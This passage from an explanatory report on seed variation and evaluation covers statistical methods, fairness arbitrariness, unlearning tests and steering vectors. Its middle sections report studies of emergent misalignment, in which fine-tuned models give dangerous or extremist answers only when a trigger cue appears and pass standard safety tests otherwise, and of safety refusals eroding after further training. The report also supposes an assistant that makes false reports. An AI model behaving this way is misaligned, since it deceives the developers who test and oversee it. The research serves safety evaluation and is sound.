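Var(δ̂) = Var(θ̂′) + Var(θ̂) − 2 Cov(θ̂′, θ̂)

If models that start with more bias than the others also tend to end with more, the covariance is positive and the uncertainty shrinks. An unpaired study gives no way to estimate the covariance, so Sellam and colleagues set it to zero. This overstates the uncertainty unless the two errors are negatively correlated, which they consider unlikely.

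In one example, doubling the length of pretraining for five runs raised accuracy on a language-inference task from 83.7% to 84.4%. The estimates for short and long training overlapped a great deal, but the paired differences almost always favoured the longer training.

A result also depends on which items happen to be on the test. The Multi-Bootstrap, the statistical method that Sellam and colleagues introduced, covers both sources of uncertainty by resampling the runs and the test items together. For the bias scores, it works as follows:

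1. Draw 25 seeds from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Recalculate the effect from these seeds and occupations.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and take the share of rounds without an improvement as the p-value.

In a paired study, the program draws each seed together with its treated and untreated models. In an unpaired study, it draws seeds for the two groups separately. If a pretrained model has several classifiers on top of it, the program averages their scores first, so that five classifiers don't count as five independent pretraining runs.

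The company with the coding assistant can use the same method. Fine-tuning lowered the false-report rate of four of its ten assistants and left the other six unchanged. Ignoring uncertainty from the prompts, a paired round shows no improvement only if it misses all four, which happens with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the company had lost track of which fine-tuned assistant came from which original, it could only compare five bad assistants in ten before fine-tuning with one in ten after, and about 3% of rounds would show no improvement. It also could not confirm that no clean assistant had become dishonest.

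The mathematical guarantee for the Multi-Bootstrap assumes many runs and many test items. With only three seeds, a round can draw just ten different combinations, too few to reliably estimate how runs vary.

### Average effect and exceptions

Continued pretraining on the altered data lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001) and hardly changed accuracy. Scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds for the untreated models, and from 0.0 to 0.4 for the treated ones. Sellam and colleagues report that bias fell for most seeds but don't say which were the exceptions, so we can't tell whether those models had little bias to lose or the remedy failed on them. Either way, the remedy reduced the bias without removing it, since the average is still well above zero.

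Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of several untreated models. The classifiers averaged 0.37 on the model from one seed and 0.57 on the model from another. That gap of 0.20 is larger than the remedy's average effect of 0.16, so the choice of seed could easily have changed the result more than the remedy did.

Pretraining from scratch on the altered data gave an average of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for continued pretraining. The p-value for this unpaired comparison was 0.132, so the difference could be due to chance. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. Researchers who ignored the uncertainty from the test items would therefore have concluded that starting from scratch works better.

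Many developers have only one untreated model to compare with. Sellam and colleagues suggest treating it as a fixed point, running the new recipe several times, and reporting where the old model falls among the new ones. On a reading-comprehension test, their 25 models beat Google's original BERT by between 1.9 and 2.9 points, at 95% confidence. This result applies only to that checkpoint, because another run of Google's recipe might have scored higher.

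### Fairer averages with less consistent decisions

The average across models can improve while the individual models disagree more. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found this with classifiers that predict students' results. They trained ten versions with different seeds and applied standard fairness methods to each. These methods aim to make errors equally common in different groups.

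On data from Brazil's university entrance exam, the methods cut the gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, the ten versions then agreed more closely than before on half of the students, but much less closely on the other half. In a second dataset, on high-school students, predictions for about 20% of students varied with the seed almost like a coin toss. The effect is not inevitable, since a different fairness method produced versions that agreed on 90% of the exam cases.

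A fairness requirement can make models less alike, even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues give a simple example in which a classifier approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. The most accurate cut-off is 0, which has a fairness gap of 0.15. Limiting the gap to 0.1 excludes this cut-off and leaves two others tied for best. People whose scores lie between those two then get different answers depending on which one the developer happens to use.

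Long and colleagues also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not limit this disagreement. Suppose m models are each wrong about a share ε of the cases in every group. If no two are wrong about the same case, they give conflicting answers on a share m × ε of all cases, up to 100%. Twenty models with a 5% error rate in every group could be perfectly fair by this measure and still give conflicting answers about every person.

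Long and colleagues address this by averaging the scores of several models. On the exam data, averages of 30 models varied no more than the original classifiers had, and on the high-school data, 17 models were enough. They acknowledge that the repeated training makes their approach hard to apply to large models.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Several runs can also give the same result and still mislead a developer if the test leaves out the conditions in which the models misbehave. The clearest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. In the original 2025 experiments, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

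*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed: mixing benign data into the training set, training on benign data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable.

Dubiński and colleagues tested mixing by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations. They trained three models with different seeds for most mixes and six for some, including those with 20% and 90% insecure code. Each model answered eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. The researchers then asked the same questions again, adding an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding tasks in the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned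 answers.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Standard questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Benign data made the models look almost completely safe on the standard questions, even when it was only a tenth of the mix. The average rate of unsafe answers over three GPT-4o models was below 0.4%, so no model can have exceeded 1.2%. The runs agreed because none of the questions contained the cue. A developer who saw only these results could reasonably have thought the remedy was reliable.

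Retraining with new seeds shows whether a result depends on chance in training, but not whether it depends on how the tester words the prompt. Resampling the test items with the Multi-Bootstrap does not show this either, because the method can only redraw questions already on the test. A developer can use the resulting interval to judge what to expect from more questions of the same kind.

Averaging over questions can also hide differences between them. On some questions, misalignment under the cue peaked at an intermediate mix and then declined as the share of insecure code grew. With six models per mix, the intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the difference.

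A topic can also serve as a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

Benign training worked better when it came afterwards than when it was mixed in. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 benign conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the coding cue fell to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without the cue. That is about ten answers in 2,400 if each of the three models answered all eight questions 100 times. The original GPT-4o gave none, so some misalignment may have survived, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it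 is for mixing.

The results for reworded prompts varied by model. Seven GPT-4.1 models were trained on prompts that asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. They gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar remark about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the remark, and the remark had little effect on GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues still consider all three remedies potentially useful, because they often lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue is present.

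### Disagreement between seeds after safety training

In one of these experiments, as in the fairness result, a remedy improved the usual score, but the outcome on other prompts depended heavily on the seed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. When a user asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler in 31% of its answers. They then trained ten more models with an added system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This gave the odd answers an innocent explanation.

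Without the system prompt, nine of these ten models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues then tested the nine with a different instruction, to be funny when role-playing. Some still never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of their answers. A developer who had trained only one model could have seen either result. Such instructions also affected the models that had not received the remedy, but in no consistent direction, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement the remedy caused.

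This analysis excluded the tenth model, in which the remedy had failed. That makes sense for studying what a successful remedy leaves behind, but any claim about the recipe has to include the failure. With one failure in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

General safety tests can also miss harmful behaviour that models learn from harmless training data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about sharing and keeping data, such as telling researchers to keep their data so that others can check the results. The models then applied the same advice to mobile app users' private data. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. The rate stayed below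 1% on the usual questions for emergent misalignment.

Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the problem, but adding good answers about privacy did. In the insecure-code experiments, a developer could have found the cue by looking through the training data for unusual features. Here the training data contain nothing objectionable and the harm appears in a different field, so the developer would have to think of testing privacy.

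### Emergent misalignment in 12 open models

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model, or in every run of the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to reproduce it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, with two seeds each. For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

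The copy trained on secure code is a better baseline than the original model, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. The difference between this copy and the one trained on insecure code shows how much further the insecure code weakened alignment. The table lists the models with a significant difference on at least one seed. A higher number means insecure code did more damage, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

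| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two of the 12 models showed emergent misalignment on both seeds, three on only the second, and seven on neither. Someone who had used only the first seed would have reported it in two models, and someone who had used only the second would have reported it in five.

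Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement, however, because the underlying numbers for each model are closer than the labels. Llama's difference of 0.99 on the first seed does not count as an effect, while a difference of 1.00 in the smaller Qwen model does. All five models also had a larger effect on the second seed. This may be a coincidence, or something the runs shared under that seed, such as the order of the examples, may have made the insecure code more harmful.

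Each significance test compares one treated checkpoint with one control checkpoint. Two copies trained on the same secure code with different seeds might also differ significantly, so a significant difference between a single pair could be due to chance variation between training runs. This is unlikely for DeepSeek-V3.1, which showed large effects on both seeds. It is harder to rule out for a model with a difference of 1 point on one seed and 0.34 on the other.

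Schreiber and Goldstein also tested stopping the fine-tuning early as a remedy. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one at which the two copies did not yet differ significantly in alignment. By then, the models had learned on average 93% of the target task, which was to write insecure code. But the right moment to stop depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 in one run and step 12 in the other, when the model had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who reused step 24 from the first run would have stopped too late in the second.

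Early stopping did not always withstand harder tests either. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 held up about as well as its copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Stopping Qwen's training early had kept the misbehaviour from appearing on the standard test but had not prevented it. How well early stopping works also depends on the training data. All 12 models became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, and stopping early enough to avoid this reduced task performance by more than a tenth.

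### Equal scores before further training

Models can match on the usual tests and still respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with one partly trained version of OLMo 2, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They made six branches and trained each on a further 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages or safety texts that criticise and revise unsafe answers. The branches therefore differ in their final pretraining data as well as by chance.

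Lu and colleagues then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated both stages with three seeds. After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety branch refused no more often than the web branch.

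Preference training, which was meant to make the answers more helpful, then weakened the refusals. Across three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The gap between the branches was widest on a set of short unsafe questions, where the rate fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points respectively.

The same happened when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. These losses varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3 points. The difference between the branches varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.0, because they compared the branches seed by seed. If the two losses had varied independently, the standard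 deviation of the difference would have been about 4.3.

The safety texts had this effect only when they came last. In another test, two branches were trained on the same safety texts and the same filtered web pages in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, preference training then reduced refusals by 2.6 points if the safety texts came last and by 12.7 points if they came first.

So two checkpoints of the coding assistant could both make false reports 1% of the time after honesty training, then make them at different rates after the next routine update. No test of false reports before the update is guaranteed to reveal this difference. To find it, the company would need a durability test like the one He and colleagues use, with the planned update as the further training.

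Lu and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation with three seeds, but not the earlier training on 500 million tokens. Some of a branch's behaviour could therefore be due to chance in that earlier stage, which repeating the later stages would not reveal. The order test makes this less likely, as does a repeat with Pythia, in which the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5. However, the Pythia branches started with different refusal rates, so Lu and colleagues treat that result only as supporting evidence.

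The effect also shrinks as the final texts become a smaller share of the training data. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint already trained on 504 billion tokens, the safety branch's advantage fell to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds. At 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was about 0.5 points. A developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the main experiment's 1% share at that scale.

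The safety branch did not keep better judgement about harm either. It also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, and harmfulness ratings from a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

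## Unlearning and editing checked against retrained models

To support a resemblance claim, the company needs to compare its fine-tuned assistants with a set of retrained models. Unlearning researchers have worked out how to make this comparison, mostly with image classifiers small enough to train hundreds of times.

### Two histograms for every example

Instead of comparing complete sets of weights, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, compare outputs, one example at a time. Their score is called KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct answer over the others. The procedure has five steps:

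1. Train 100 models on all the data except the forget set.
2. Train another 100 models on all the data, then apply the unlearning method to each.
3. Take one example and record its margin in all 200 models.
4. Sort each group's margins into the same 20 bins, which gives two histograms.
5. Calculate how far apart the histograms are, then repeat for other examples from the forget set, the retained data and a validation set.

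The distance in the last step is the KL divergence:

KL = Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Pᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin i, and Qᵢ is the share of unlearned models. Identical histograms score 0. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned ones split 80 to 20, the score is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a share of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. This caps the score at about 12, roughly an example's score when the two groups have no bin in common.

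Even a perfect method would rarely score exactly 0. If one retrained model in 100 falls in a bin that contains no unlearned models, that model alone adds about 0.07 to the score (0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00001)). A method's score should therefore be compared with the score of retraining itself, which Georgiev and colleagues plot alongside the methods they test.

KLoM improves on an earlier test called U-LiRA, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a model unlearned an example or never saw it. An unlearning method passes if the attacker does no better than guessing. But a method that ruins the model also passes, because the attacker can't learn anything from a model that gives the same output for every input. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA result from gradient ascent by making it so aggressive that validation accuracy fell by 20%. KLoM penalises such methods because a ruined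 model's outputs don't match those of retrained models.

On two image datasets, earlier unlearning methods often scored worse than leaving the original models unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a known target for each example. Gradient ascent raises the loss on each forgotten example, but the developer does not know what loss a retrained model would have, and different examples reach that level at different times. When they fine-tuned the original models towards the outputs of actual retrained models, they matched the retrained distribution closely with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Partial retraining took more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

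A developer who already had the retrained model's outputs would not need to unlearn, but a data attribution method can predict those outputs, and unlearning with the predictions worked nearly as well. The predictions came from 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data, although 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. These models need to be trained only once for each dataset, but for a large language model this would be far more expensive than anyone could afford.

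Because KLoM scores each example separately, it cannot show whether the same few models fail on every prompt or different models fail on different prompts. To find out, a developer would also have to calculate each model's overall failure rate.

### The first unlearning competition

In 2023 nearly 1,200 teams entered an unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model guessed people's ages from photographs, and the teams had to make it forget certain users in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) explains how the organisers scored the entries.

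The organisers fixed δ at a small value and estimated ε from how easily a test could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the outputs of many unlearned and many retrained models, and looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the two groups. Let r be the share of retrained models that this rule mistakes for unlearned ones, and u the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones. The estimate is

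ε̂ = max( ln((1 − δ − r) / u), ln((1 − δ − u) / r) )

With δ close to zero, a rule that gets 10% of each group wrong gives an ε estimate of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A rule that gets half of each group wrong is no better than guessing and gives an estimate of 0. The organisers used the rule that gave the largest estimate for each photograph, but another test might separate the groups better, so a small estimate does not guarantee a small ε.

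Each photograph received points that halved with every 0.5 increase in ε̂. The organisers averaged the points and lowered the result if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones. The method with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the model's weights and received the largest accuracy penalty.

To save compute, the competition's organisers ran each method 512 times on a single original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For the later report, they trained 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones in each of 20 repetitions. The ranking stayed largely the same, but one method had scored too low in the competition. That method adds no deliberate noise, so its 512 results from one starting model may have been too alike to cover the range of retrained models. Training 1,024 models of each kind once and reusing them for all 20 repetitions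 gave similar scores with much less compute.

A company that has released one assistant is in the same position as the competition entrants. A method that always turned this assistant into the same clean model would fail the test, even if that model were a typical retrained one. The test, like the definition it is based on, evaluates a method rather than a single checkpoint.

The organisers acknowledge that there is little point in approximate unlearning if checking it takes more compute than retraining. A developer could check a method once and then use it repeatedly, but only if its performance carries over to new data. When the organisers applied the leading methods to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no tuning, some no longer beat older methods.

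### Equal loss with different outputs

Checks that take less compute can be misleading. The most common one compares the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. In the competition, methods with similar accuracy gaps often had very different forgetting scores.

Unlearning methods can match each other in both accuracy and loss and still differ in how closely they reproduce a retrained network's outputs. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested this by making small networks forget all the examples of one handwritten digit. Four methods left the networks with zero accuracy on that digit and nearly the same average loss, between 4.37 and 4.40. Yet the worst method's outputs were about 58 times as far from the retrained network's as the best method's were.

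Part of the explanation is that these methods have a different goal from retraining. Retraining minimises the loss on the retained data, R. Many unlearning methods minimise R − ρF, where F is the loss on the forget set and ρ is the weight given to forgetting. They therefore overshoot even when they reach their goal exactly. In linear regression with a single forgotten example, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' outputs on it is

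gap = a / (1 − a) × e, where a = ρK / n

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, and n is the number of training examples. K is the example's leverage, which is larger when the retained data contain little that resembles it. The method overshoots by 11% of e if a is 0.1, by all of e if a is 0.5, and by nine times e if a is 0.9. So the same ρ can be harmless for an ordinary example and far too strong for an unusual one.

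SimNPO had the smallest gap because its weights on the forgotten examples had shrunk almost to zero, which effectively switched off the forgetting term. When Zhao and colleagues swapped one setting between SimNPO and NPO, the two methods' results also swapped. The reference was the original network trained further without the digit, so the comparison shows large differences between methods but not how these compare with the differences between independently retrained networks.

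On a language model with about 1 billion parameters, leverage-based scores modestly predicted which retained examples unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. Simpler measures, such as the loss on each example, did about as well.

Tests on the original examples can also miss knowledge that appears on slightly altered ones. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice. For over 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10, they found altered versions that showed leftover knowledge, meaning the unlearned model tended to recognise them where a retrained one did not. Two retrained models would also disagree about some altered images, so this share is hard to interpret without the same figure for a pair of retrained models.

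### Invented facts and retraining noise

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung directly measured the differences between retrained language models. They used nine small models from five open families, with between 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five seeds. They call each of the 45 combinations of model and seed a cell.

In each cell, they continued a base model's pretraining on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, each in several phrasings. Four facts were to be forgotten and four retained. To make the retrained reference, they repeated the training without the four facts to be forgotten. They then applied four or five unlearning methods, each at four settings, to the model that had learned all eight facts. This gave 16 or 20 candidates per cell and 820 in total.

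Because the facts are invented, the model could have learned them only from the forget set, so in this case untraining and unlearning are the same.

Yang and Yeung measured knowledge by the loss on the correct answer, which is −ln(p) nats if the model gives that answer probability p. A lower loss indicates better knowledge of the answer. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of one half and 6.9 nats at one in a thousand. Each additional nat means the probability is lower by a factor of about 2.7.

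The reference model for one cell in each family was trained three times. Training at low numerical precision is not exactly repeatable, and the three references differed. A family's retraining noise is the 90th percentile of the per-fact differences in loss between its references, measured on phrasings that appeared nowhere in training. It ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93. In the noisiest family, two references could differ by a factor of nearly 19 in the probability of a correct answer, although neither had seen the fact. A retrained model is one draw from a distribution, so a candidate that differs from it by less than the noise may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

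### Matching on familiar phrasings

Researchers commonly judge unlearning by how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well on this measure still retained the facts when tested on new phrasings. Their loss there averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which made the correct answer about 17 times as probable as it should have been.

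Yang and Yeung used 16 more invented facts, which appeared in no model's training, as controls to set the never-learned level. For each candidate, they measured the change in loss from the base model on the forgotten facts and on the controls. If the candidate lacks the forgotten facts, the two sets of changes should be similar. A rank test rejects the candidate if the changes on the forgotten facts are too low compared with those on the controls.

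This test can reject a candidate only if there are enough control facts. With four forgotten facts and n control facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose 4 items from n + 4. Testing 20 candidates at the 5% level requires a p-value as low as 0.05/20, or 1/400. With four controls the smallest p-value is 1/70, so the test could not reject any candidate, and it rejected none of the 820. With 16 controls the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498.

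Passing means only that the test found no leftover knowledge. Yang and Yeung called a candidate equivalent if it was within the median retraining noise of the never-learned level, and 28% of the 322 candidates that passed met that standard.

### Pass marks that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung first combined this test with two fixed limits, both set at 0.5 nats. One limited the loss on the retained facts. The other limited the difference measured after a round trip, in which they taught a candidate the forgotten facts again and compared its outputs on other text with the original model's. A model that had lost only the facts should roughly match the original again, while collateral damage would persist.

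Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed every test. When Yang and Yeung applied the same tests to the retrained reference, it failed in 44 of the 45 cells, so the candidates' failures don't necessarily mean that the methods were poor.

| Fixed pass mark | Original model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on retained facts | Passed in 4 of 45 cells | Passed in 11 of 45 cells |
| Round trip | Passed in 14 of 45 cells | Passed in 7 of 45 cells |

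The original model had learned the retained facts and undergone no unlearning, yet its median loss on them was 1.20 nats, because its training had not taught them well enough to meet the limit. The round trip had a similar problem, because extra training moves any model, and longer training generally moved the models further.

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on what retraining achieves. A candidate still had to pass the test for leftover knowledge, and its typical loss on the forgotten facts could differ from the reference's by no more than the family's retraining noise. They judged damage to other knowledge relative to the original model, with a similar allowance for noise. Across 15 of the 45 cells, 38 candidates met these criteria.

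In those 15 cells, the best candidate by the new criteria was on average 0.80 nats from the reference on new phrasings, while the candidate that matched the reference best on trained phrasings was 5.17 nats away. The 0.80 figure is low partly because the selection used the same measure, but the 5.17 figure shows that a match on trained phrasings can be a very poor guide to behaviour on new ones.

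When the tolerance is based on retraining noise, a less repeatable training recipe makes it easier to pass. The Qwen family had the noisiest retraining and supplied 29 of the 38 passes. When Yang and Yeung applied the lowest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four candidates passed. The wider tolerance is reasonable for claiming that a treated model resembles a retrained one, because a treated model shouldn't have to be closer to the reference than another retrained model is. But passing under a wide tolerance is weaker evidence about what knowledge the model retains. The tolerances are also uncertain, because each comes from only three references.

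### Facts that a model can infer

Retrained references are expensive, so developers would like to do without them. The control facts show how a model handles something it has never learned, but they can replace a retrained reference only if a retrained model would know no more about the forgotten facts than about the controls.

Suppose a company deletes a page that gives an author's birthplace as Lisbon. A retrained model may still guess Lisbon if the remaining pages describe her childhood beside the Tagus, but it probably won't if they don't mention her childhood. The right amount of remaining knowledge differs between these cases, but a developer who sees only the candidates' answers and control results might see no difference.

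Yang and Yeung turn this into a theorem about any fixed rule for choosing a candidate without seeing the reference. Such a rule can receive the same observations in two situations where the reference's level of knowledge differs. It must then choose the same candidate in both, so if no candidate is adequate in both, it chooses wrongly in at least one. Under their assumptions, a rule that always chooses correctly exists only if the developer can work out the reference's level of knowledge from the available observations. The theorem covers methods that rely on never-learned facts in this way, but does not rule out others, such as those that use the weights or knowledge of the training process.

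The problem appeared in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. A model retrained without some of the questions still had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on them, because their answers follow the same style as the remaining ones. The loss on new control questions was about 8 nats. The test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three repetitions because their losses on the removed questions were too low compared with the controls, but the retrained model would have failed by that standard too.

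Yang and Yeung propose a way to detect such cases in advance. They put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and check how well the model then answers. In a controlled experiment where they varied how far the retained text implied each fact, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the knowledge that retraining removed. However, the method requires a developer to find the evidence. That is feasible for a fact such as a birthplace, but a tendency to make false reports could come from thousands of passages, none of which implies it alone.

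Even where the facts cannot be inferred, a model with its knowledge intact can pass tests that examine only its outputs.

### Representations inside the network

One response is to look inside the model. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) compare each record's representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes just before its final output. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, with ten seeds for each, and tested four unlearning methods on forget sets of three sizes. On average, all four methods passed the usual output tests, as accuracy held up and an attacker could barely tell which records had been in the training data.

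Two networks can compute the same thing in different internal coordinates, much as two maps of a town can have north in different places. To make the coordinates comparable, Cosma and Finke gave each original network and its retrained reference the same seed. They then measured how closely the unlearned and retrained networks' representations of a record point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same, and calculated

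gap = mean similarity on forgotten records − median similarity on retained records

A negative gap means the unlearned network differs more from the retrained one on forgotten records than on retained ones. The gap was negative for all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly negative for 10 of them.

The evidence is weaker than this count suggests. The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047. The formula also subtracts a median from a mean, and similarities on retained records had a tail of low values, which pulls their mean below their median. With the original formula, all 12 gaps were significant in a simpler test. When Cosma and Finke used the mean for both, only 3 remained significant in that test, and 5 of the 12 gaps changed sign.

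In a check, the measure averaged about zero when applied to two retrained networks. Those networks had different seeds, whereas the main test compares networks that share a seed, so the check does not quite reproduce the test's conditions.

The main experiments also used all the training data in every step. When Cosma and Finke used small batches, as most developers do, the gap became positive for three of the four methods. Removing records changes which remaining records are in each batch, so a shared seed no longer keeps the two networks aligned. Developers of large models would need a measure that does not depend on the coordinates.

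Cosma and Finke also propose a measure that needs no retrained model. It tests whether a forgotten record is closer to its nearest retained neighbour inside the unlearned network than retained records typically are to theirs. A score of 0.5 is typical of retained records. The clearest result came from a network trained to classify gender from photographs of faces. Before unlearning, photographs of the people to be forgotten scored between 0.73 and 0.94, depending on the number of people. None of the methods brought the score to 0.5, and one overshot to 0.24 on the smallest forget set.

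But a retrained network does not necessarily score 0.5. On the tabular datasets, the retrained networks deviated from 0.5 in much the same way as the unlearned ones, which suggests that the data caused the deviations. The face result shows that the network had organised its representations around identity, but determining how much of this structure successful unlearning should remove still requires retrained networks.

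### Edits on separately trained models

A weight edit that is useful in one model may have a different effect in a retrained copy. There is little evidence on this. Yang and Yeung's experiment is among the more informative because it covers five seeds per model and has a retrained reference in every cell.

Two of the methods edit the weights directly. The task vector method trains a separate copy on the forgotten facts alone, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the model. The other method learns a mask that switches off selected weights in one type of layer. The remaining three methods, gradient ascent, NPO, and KL reversion, are loss-based and retrain all the weights. KL reversion trains the model to answer like the base model on the forgotten facts and like the original model on the retained ones.

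| Method | Type | Candidates that passed after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Weight space | 16% |
| Task vector | Weight space | 4% |
| Gradient ascent | Loss-based | 4% |
| NPO | Loss-based | 4% |
| KL reversion | Loss-based | 0% |

The loss-based methods mostly suppressed the phrasings they had trained on, and the test for leftover knowledge rejected 77% to 87% of their candidates. The weight-space methods were better at making the model forget a fact in every phrasing but damaged the retained facts. The mask and KL reversion are especially useful to compare because they have the same objective and differ mainly in which weights they may change.

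The mask's lead may be partly due to the tolerances. The mask works only with the type of layer found in three of the five families, including Qwen, which had the widest tolerance. The five seeds also share a base model, so the experiment does not show whether a mask would work on a base model pretrained again from scratch.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards honesty. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied steering vectors from one training run to models trained from other random seeds. In Pythia models with 70 million parameters, a vector from one seed had the opposite of its intended effect on a model trained from another. The vector worked only after it was rotated into the second model's coordinates, which requires just a batch of activations from both models. In a toy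 network whose runs shared their input and output weights, some directions transferred without rotation.

The paper extrapolates from a very small model to predict reversal between any two independently trained large models. If this is right, the company could not take an honesty vector from this year's assistant and add it unchanged to next year's. It could still repeat the procedure that found the vector, and any claim about how reliable editing is would have to be about that procedure.

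The strength of the intervention may also need adjusting for each model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) steered groups of models that researchers had trained by different methods to show the same behaviour. The suitable steering strength often differed between models in a group. In a small, informal check, using the lowest of these strengths for the whole group tended to hide effects that were clear at each model's own setting. These models differ by training method as well as by chance, so the result does not show how much the suitable strength would vary between models that differ only in random seed.

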